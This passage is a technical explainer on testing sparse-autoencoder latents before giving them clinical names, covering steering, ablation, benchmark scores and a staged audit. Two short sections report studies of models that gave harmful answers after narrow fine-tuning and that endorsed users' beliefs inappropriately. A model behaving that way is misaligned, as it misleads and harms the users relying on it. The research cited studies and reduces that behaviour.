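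The methods also did poorly at ranking latents by steering effect. Across 28 comparisons, the discovery score that had selected the candidates ranked the latent with the largest effect first in 3, the size of the probe's slope did so in 1, and the gradient estimate did so in 16. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that the discovery score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the gap between rank and effect but doesn't measure how common that gap is.

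The gradient estimate remained useful when the steering amount equaled the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most latents. Strong steering can produce activations unlike any that occur when the model reads ordinary text, so its effects may be weak evidence of what the latent normally does.

The paper reports that over 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the range of variation among the compared prompts. This is weak evidence that steering is unnatural, because each group had at most eleven prompts. Differences within a group can cover at most ten of the space's 768 or more dimensions, so almost any direction would lie mostly outside them.

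None of the tasks varied text layout. The results are a good reason not to infer a latent's effect from its activations, but they don't show that a latent's effect reveals what it represents.

### One latent, two behaviours

A case from OpenAI shows why a strong effect isn't enough to name a latent. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied one model that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on inaccurate health information, and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they collected good and bad replies to the same prompts and kept the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the good and bad replies.

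They then steered with each latent. More of these latents changed the faulty behaviour than did latents from a set of 100 chosen by difference in activation, which agrees with the discovery score results. But the same latent ranked first for both models. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% in one model and undesirable validation by 40% in the other.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing called this latent the "provocative" feature. In ordinary web text, it was most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it made replies aggressive and extreme. If they had studied only the first model, "misalignment" would have seemed a good name for it. They also measured the typical effect of steering with random latents, which helps show how much of a change comes simply from disturbing the model. The "depressed mood" team would need the same comparison, because a disturbed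 model might change its diagnosis for no medical reason.

### Latents that follow a written number

Conversely, a latent can follow a variable closely but have little effect when steered. For a personal project, a developer fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 E4B to adopt a personality specified by numbers in its instructions, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Several latents followed the supplied number with correlations of up to about 0.9, so they looked like controls for personality, but steering them produced little or no reliable change.

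The developer then computed a direction from the difference between prompts that expressed a trait strongly and prompts that expressed it weakly. Steering with this direction did change the personality of the replies. The 32 latents most closely aligned with it included 11 of the latents that distinguished anxious from calm language, but none of the number-tracking latents for neuroticism. The number-tracking latents seem to respond to the written value much as the header detector responds to the header.

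The failure to steer is limited evidence about what the latents represent, because the model had hardly learned to follow the supplied neuroticism value. Across 90 replies, that value had a correlation of only −0.015 with the neuroticism expressed in the reply, which left little behaviour for the latents to control. The gap between detecting and steering also isn't universal. When the developer analysed refusals of harmful requests in the same way, 13 of the top 32 latents for detecting were also among the top 32 for steering. This was an informal experiment, mostly on one model, so it illustrates the mistake but is weak evidence of how common it is.

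### Removing a known confound

Ablation can more convincingly answer the narrower question of how much a classifier depends on a known confound. Marks, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) with a classifier for profession. In its training texts, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The same problem arises when every depressed patient's note has the template and no other note does.

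In their method, SHIFT, a person looks through the latents that influence the classifier and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. They then tested the classifier on balanced texts, where men and women were equally common in both professions. Gender accuracy is the share of texts for which the classifier's answer correctly predicts the person's gender, so 50%, the rate expected by chance, is ideal. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier performed worst.

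| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained without the confound | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT can edit the classifier without balanced texts, which is useful when different classes come from different data sources, as Marks and colleagues point out. But a hospital without balanced texts couldn't check whether the edit had worked. The method also depends on a person recognising the irrelevant latents. Gender is easy to recognise in a list of latents for a profession classifier, but a person would probably overlook a header detector with a clinical name, as CAST's automated naming seems to have done.

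*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judgment with an automatic choice of latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included the resulting test among their measures of SAE quality and called it Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). For professors and nurses, it works as follows:

1. Collect biographies with all four combinations of profession and gender as the balanced set. Make a biased set with only male professors and female nurses.
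2. Train a linear classifier for profession on the biased set.
3. Train a second probe to predict gender, and select the latents that contribute most to its predictions.
4. Set these latents to zero and measure the first classifier's accuracy for profession on the balanced set.

The score compares this accuracy with the classifier's accuracy before ablation and with that of a probe trained directly on the desired concept:

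$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

A score of 1 means ablation closed the whole gap. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining closed 86% of the gap in the table above.

The automatic version does much worse on recent SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the test five times on each of four public SAEs, ablating ten latents each time.

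| SAE | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, about 16,000 latents | 0.287 |
| Gemma-2-2B, about 65,000 latents | 0.174 |
| GPT-2 small, about 32,000 latents | 0.128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 latents | 0.121 |

If a classifier started at 62% accuracy and could reach 93%, these scores would bring it to between 66% and 71%. Most of gender's influence remains after the ablation, probably in part because other latents carry the same information. Karvonen and colleagues note that zeroing latents fully removes a concept only if researchers have found every latent that carries it. They also found that, for most types of SAE, scores fall as dictionaries grow, perhaps because larger dictionaries split a concept among more latents. A template could easily be harder to remove than gender, because its headers, bullets and separators may each have their own latents.

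Ablating more latents helps only up to a point. In the smaller Gemma dictionary, the score rose to 0.410 with 50 latents and fell to 0.302 with 500, probably because the ablation had started to remove information about profession as well.

A low score can also result from a flaw in the test. Chanin applied SCR to artificial activations whose true features he knew. When he ablated ten latents, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When he ablated 500, better SAEs tended to score lower than worse ones. On real activations, the score with ten latents ablated fell during training for two of the four SAEs he followed. He therefore advises against using SCR to evaluate SAEs.

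Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report that their method improved SCR at every level of sparsity on Pythia 160M, but on Gemma 2 2B only when more than about 110 latents were active on average. Given Chanin's results, these differences in SCR are weak evidence about which training method separates concepts better.

The score isn't arbitrary, though, since it fell from 0.208 to about zero when Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma SAE's latents. A hospital could still run the four steps on its own notes, with the template in place of gender and depression in place of profession. If accuracy on balanced notes rose after ablation, the hospital would know its classifier had relied on the template. If accuracy didn't rise, the classifier might still rely on the template through latents the hospital hadn't ablated.

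### Ablating a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the wrong cue. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) instead remove unwanted directions while they fine-tune a language model, a method they call concept ablation fine-tuning. If $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - \sum_{j=1}^{m} (u_j \cdot h)\,u_j$$

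This removes everything along those directions, whether or not an SAE latent fires.

Casademunt and colleagues tried the method on three fine-tuning tasks. One involved emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, as training on the inaccurate health information did. Their method reduced these answers about tenfold without changing the training data or harming performance on the training task.

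The result suggests that the removed directions contributed to the harmful answers. It doesn't confirm that each direction was named correctly, because removing a direction that blends two concepts removes part of both. If a hospital removed a "template" direction before training a risk model, it would therefore need to test the model on plain-text notes to check that it could still recognise the symptom.

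## What should be checked before a feature gets a clinical name?

A team that ablates a misnamed latent or steers with it will probably misread the result, so the team should check the name before intervening. Many of the checks need only the notes and activations the team already has.

### How a latent gets its name

To name a latent, researchers usually collect the texts where its value is highest, mark the tokens where it fires, and ask a person or a language model what the texts have in common. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), for example, uses the ten texts with the highest values.

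Naming a feature from its strongest examples favours whatever those texts share. In the corpus of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative notes, the template latent fires on 900 notes, 800 of them positive. Suppose the condition is depression. If a labeller sees ten notes drawn at random from the 900, there is a 31% chance that all ten are about depressed patients. "Depressed mood" would then seem a reasonable name. With 40 notes, the chance is below 1%. But the strongest examples aren't drawn at random, and if the latent's value is even slightly higher in psychiatric notes, the top 40 could all be about depressed patients too.

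People also find themes in the strongest examples of random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that scored highest on various directions in BERT's activations. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 real coordinates and 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, but in only 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. So a shared theme is weak evidence that a direction represents that theme. The choice of corpus also matters. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions based on three different corpora.

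Automatic labels have similar problems. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) analyzes feature descriptions that a judge model had marked wrong because they didn't match the automatic labels. The label was at fault in 43.5% of these cases and the description in 27%. The analysis covers only mismatches, so it doesn't give the overall rate of bad labels.

A filter that uses only the labels can't correct a wrong label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes formatting latents by asking a language model which labels describe generic formatting. A header detector labelled "depressed mood" would pass this filter, as one of CAST's mislabelled latents probably did.

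### What layout alone can predict

The easiest check is to count the notes for each combination of source, layout and label. These counts show which comparisons are possible, but they cover only the layouts someone thought to count and don't involve the latent.

The next check is a format-only baseline. The team trains a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis using only format traits, such as the number of headers, bullets, line breaks, placeholders and words. It then compares the classifier's AUC with the latent's on the same held-out notes. In the example, both are 0.85.

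This comparison can mislead. The symptom latent does respond to the symptom, yet its AUC of 0.78 is below the baseline. A high baseline means that the collection can't rule out a format explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is right.

Using the same traits to predict whether the latent fires is more informative. The team should do this separately for depressed patients and the others, because otherwise the traits can predict a symptom latent just by predicting the diagnosis. In the table, as before, the template and the symptom are assumed to be unrelated within each group.

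| Latent | AUC for the diagnosis | AUC of layout for firing, all notes | AUC of layout for firing, depressed patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template latent | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blend that fires on either | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Symptom latent | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The last column separates the template latent from the symptom latent. The separation will be less clear if staff write longer or more structured notes for sicker patients, because layout will then predict the symptom latent too. The column also doesn't cover any trait that the team left out of the classifier.

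Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, ran comparable baselines for a model that reads coded hospital events, such as drugs and laboratory results, instead of free text. They predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV from the first 48 hours of each stay. SAE latents had an AUC of 0.836, lower than the 0.864 from counting how often each code occurred. With the full record, the latents reached 0.997, but Sainsbury and colleagues discount that figure because events near the end of a stay can reveal the outcome. These results show that a high AUC needs to be compared with a simple baseline, though they don't test the effect of format, since coded events have no layout.

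### Weak activations and silent notes

A plot of the latent's value at every token shows where it fires. The team can then total the values on headers, punctuation, symptom words and everything else. If nearly all of the total falls on "Chief complaint", the name "depressed mood" is doubtful. The name could still be right, because a header's activations can carry information from the text before it, as Wu and colleagues proposed for their wound latent. A latent may also fire on symptom words only when they appear inside the template, and a plot of template notes alone can't show this.

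Labellers should see weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B describe each latent from 40 snippets of 32 tokens. Descriptions based on the strongest snippets were concise and specific but did worse at identifying weaker activations. Descriptions based on snippets from all ten deciles of activation covered more of the range, but some were too broad to be useful.

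For the header latent, the examples with moderate activation might include notes on a sprained ankle and a chest infection under the same header. Notes where the latent doesn't activate can be even more informative, because a depressed patient's note that doesn't activate "depressed mood" is direct evidence against the name. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes showing the explaining model both kinds of example by grouping snippets by activation strength and including a group from documents where the latent is inactive.

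Short snippets can hide the cause of an activation. If a latent fires on the word "hopeless" only when a header appears 50 tokens earlier, a labeller who sees only 32 tokens will see the word but not the header. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to describe such latents poorly. And if every depressed patient's note has the header and no other note does, sampling across the whole range of activation strengths won't separate the header from the symptom, because they appear together at every level.

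### Labellers who don't know the hypothesis

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reviewing automatic descriptions, which three experts tried on the 16,384 latents of a Gemma-2-9B SAE. The reviewer looks for a pattern in 20 examples, five from each quarter of the activation range, before reading three language models' descriptions of the latent. For doubtful latents, the tool highlights repeated wording in one panel and similar meaning in another. One of its error categories, "Missed Syntax", is for descriptions that omit a shared surface pattern, as would happen if a latent that detects headers were named "depressed mood".

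Before a feature gets a clinical name, its labellers should work without knowing that the study is about depression or which notes are positive. Mu and Chen, by contrast, told their labelling model in the prompt that the classifier predicted death. The team should also mix in some random directions to measure how often its labellers find a theme where there is none. At least one labeller should come from outside medicine, because clinicians may be so used to headers that they skip over them.

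Agreement among labellers is encouraging, but it can reflect a shared habit. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among three language models as a sign of reliability, and they add separate scores because the models may have the same biases. Blinding is also limited, because when every example contains both the header and the symptom, even a careful labeller can only mention both.

### Does the description predict new activations?

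A description should let someone predict where the latent fires in texts that weren't used to name it. In the test Paulo and colleagues call detection, a language model reads the description and judges which new texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the latent. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.59 for detection scores.

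A wrong name can do well on such a test. Suppose the judge can tell perfectly whether a note is about a depressed patient, and uses the name "depressed mood" to predict where the template latent fires. Depressed patients account for 89% of the notes where the latent fires and 18% of those where it doesn't, so the name gets an AUC of 0.85, compared with 1.00 for the name "template". The team should therefore always test a rival description based on layout.

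The test should also include difficult negative examples. Delisle and Tan used texts on which a latent was inactive but another latent with a similar direction fired. They also took the examples for naming and testing from separate articles, and had two language models test each other's descriptions. For the template latent, the best negatives are notes on depressed patients that don't use the template. When these are the only negatives, the AUC of the label "depressed mood" falls to 0.44, while that of "template" stays at 1.00.

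*Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that tests like detection penalise descriptions that are too narrow. Tests in which a model writes new texts from the description penalise those that are too broad. A team needs both kinds of test to catch both errors.

A single score for a latent is not very reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated such tests on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. For detection, it was 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models when only the wording of the description changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew different examples from the same corpus. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.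 A team should therefore average scores over several draws. Averaging won't correct a wrong name, though, and van der Ben and colleagues say they tested consistency, not whether the scores measure interpretability.

A description that predicts well in one kind of text may fail in another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian and selected latents of Gemma-3-27B that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version. Latents with content labels missed the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. Karne treats this gap as an upper bound because he selected the latents on English and Russian. The latents also missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the identical text in Latin letters, which the selection can't explain. Nothing in the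 labels indicated either failure. Karne tested changes in language and alphabet, not clinical layout, but a name learned from template notes could fail in the same way on a patient's own message.

### Feature sensitivity

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that needs no description. Sensitivity is the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They measured it in four steps:

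1. Search 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 snippets that activate the latent, ten of them the strongest.
2. Give the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of new texts on which the latent fires.

They applied this to 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma-2-2B. After they excluded rare latents and those that often stopped firing on shortened examples, 2,061 remained. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Within that group, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. So a latent can have a clear theme and still fail to fire on many texts that fit it.

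Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain why some generated texts fail to activate a latent. In a blinded check, human annotators rated 79% of 62 such texts as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83% of real examples. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate of one latent's sensitivity. A latent that fires on 70% of similar texts has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. The more serious problem for a clinical name is that the language model imitates the examples, so if they all contain "Chief complaint", the new texts probably will too. A latent that detects only that header could then have perfect sensitivity. To test the name, the team should also have the model write descriptions of low mood in other layouts. If sensitivity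 is high on the imitations and low on these texts, the latent fires reliably on texts like its examples, but its name is wrong or too broad.

### Does the latent recur in another SAE?

Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs from three random starting points and matched latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. At layer 6, only 21% of latents had a similarity above 0.7 across all pairs of runs. This is a demanding threshold, since two random directions in the 384-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.05. The team recommends treating individual latents as illustrative, not as stable biomarkers.

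At the input layer, 42.3% of latents recurred. Nearly half of the latents there fired on a single type of code, and Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the greater stability to this link with particular inputs. A "Chief complaint" detector is also closely linked to particular tokens, so it may recur more reliably than a latent for the many ways of describing low mood. Recurrence is therefore a reason to trust a latent more, but not a reason to choose the symptom name over the header name. The 21% comes from a small model of coded events, and an SAE trained on clinical text could give a quite different figure.

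### What clinicians can confirm

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on the vectors that a search system uses to match medical questions with passages. A language model named each latent from the five passages and five questions that activated it most strongly, plus two passages that did not activate it. The same model then predicted from the name whether the latent would fire on other texts. For one SAE, these predictions correlated with actual firing at 0.44 on the corpus used for naming and at 0.23 to 0.33 on five other corpora. A list of each latent's most distinctive words predicted firing almost exactly as well on the original corpus, so vocabulary alone may be enough to pass much of this test.

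Five clinicians did a similar task for 30 latents, rating from 1 to 4 how likely each latent was to fire on a passage. Their average ratings correlated at 0.81 with actual firing and had an AUC of 0.92. They were right about 27 of the 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms.

These results are promising, but 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 73% and 98%. Bouchacourt and Brison acknowledge the small scale. They drew the 30 latents from the 60 with the best automated scores, so the result doesn't describe a typical latent. The task also had no rival descriptions. If clinicians used the name "depressed mood" to judge the template latent on ordinary notes from the example corpus, they would be right about 85% of the time. Clinicians' expertise is most useful for questions that a language model or a layperson may get wrong, such as whether a note describes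 low mood, grief or a denied symptom.

### An audit in order of cost

No established standard sets an order or thresholds for these checks. The order proposed here runs roughly from least to most effort. A team should choose its thresholds before it sees any results, and make them stricter if the latent will be part of a monitor for suicide risk.

| Check | Stop and drop the symptom name | Weaken the name | Continue |
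|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count notes by source, layout and label | A layout always occurs with one label and never with the other | Its share differs by over 20 points between labels | Smaller differences |
| 2. Predict firing from layout, within each label | AUC above 0.95 | AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 | AUC below 0.60 |
| 3. Plot activation by token | Over 90% on layout tokens, whatever the note is about | 30% to 90% on layout tokens | Under 30% |
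| 4. Blind naming from the whole range | Most labellers describe a layout | Labellers disagree | Most describe low mood |
| 5. Predict new activations, with difficult negatives and five draws | A layout description does better on average | AUC below 0.70 in any draw | At least 0.70 in every draw, and better than the layout description |
| 6. Measure sensitivity in new layouts, 50 texts each | Below 0.2 in all of them | Below 0.8 in any | At least 0.8 in all |
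| 7. Train two more SAEs | Never | No match in one or both | A match in both |
| 8. Have clinicians label a crossed set of texts | Within-format AUC near 0.5 in every layout | Below 0.8 in some layouts | At least 0.8 in all |

If the team stops at the first check, it needs new texts before it can give the latent a symptom name. If it stops at a later check, the evidence favours another name. The first three checks could take a day or two. The next three need labellers, some new texts and a language model. The last two need computing time and clinicians.

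For the latent that detects the header, the first check weakens the case for the clinical name, because the header's share differs by 70 points between depressed patients' notes and the others. The second check gives an AUC of 1.00, which ends the audit, but only if the team included the header among the traits. If they counted only bullets and words, the latent might pass. They would then see the problem in the token plot, where all of the activation falls on "Chief complaint", in notes about ankles as well as notes about mood. The team can keep the latent and call it "Chief complaint header".

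The blended latent is harder to catch. Layout predicts its firing with an AUC of 0.93 among depressed patients, which weakens the case for the name but doesn't settle it. The latent may still pass the sensitivity check, because it fires on low mood in a plain paragraph. Only the texts in the crossed set that have the header but no depressive symptom show that it also fires on other content, such as a note about an ankle. The audit should therefore include the crossed set even when a feature has passed every earlier check.

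The symptom latent passes the second check with an AUC of 0.50. The clinicians should label what each text describes, not whether the patient has depression, because some depressed patients' notes don't describe their mood.

### Wording the claim

The wording should match the evidence:

- **The latent differs between groups in one collection:** "In notes from this hospital, the latent is more active for patients with depression (AUC 0.85). Layout predicts the diagnosis equally well."
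- **It also passes the crossed test and the other checks:** "The latent responds to descriptions of low mood in the four layouts we tested."
- **The result also holds at another hospital, and interventions change the diagnosis but not the layout:** "The latent responds to descriptions of low mood in the layouts and hospitals we tested, and the model uses it when judging whether a patient is depressed."

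Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist for automated interpretability scores. A paper that gives a latent a clinical name should also report:

- the number of notes for each source, layout and label;
- the AUC of the format-only baseline, next to the latent's pooled and within-format AUCs;
- how many latents the team searched, and how it chose this one;
- strong, weak and silent examples, with enough surrounding text to show the headers;
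- who or what named the latent, with the prompt and what the labellers knew;
- the scores of rival descriptions, with their spread across draws;
- the checks that the latent failed, and the layouts and hospitals that nobody tested.
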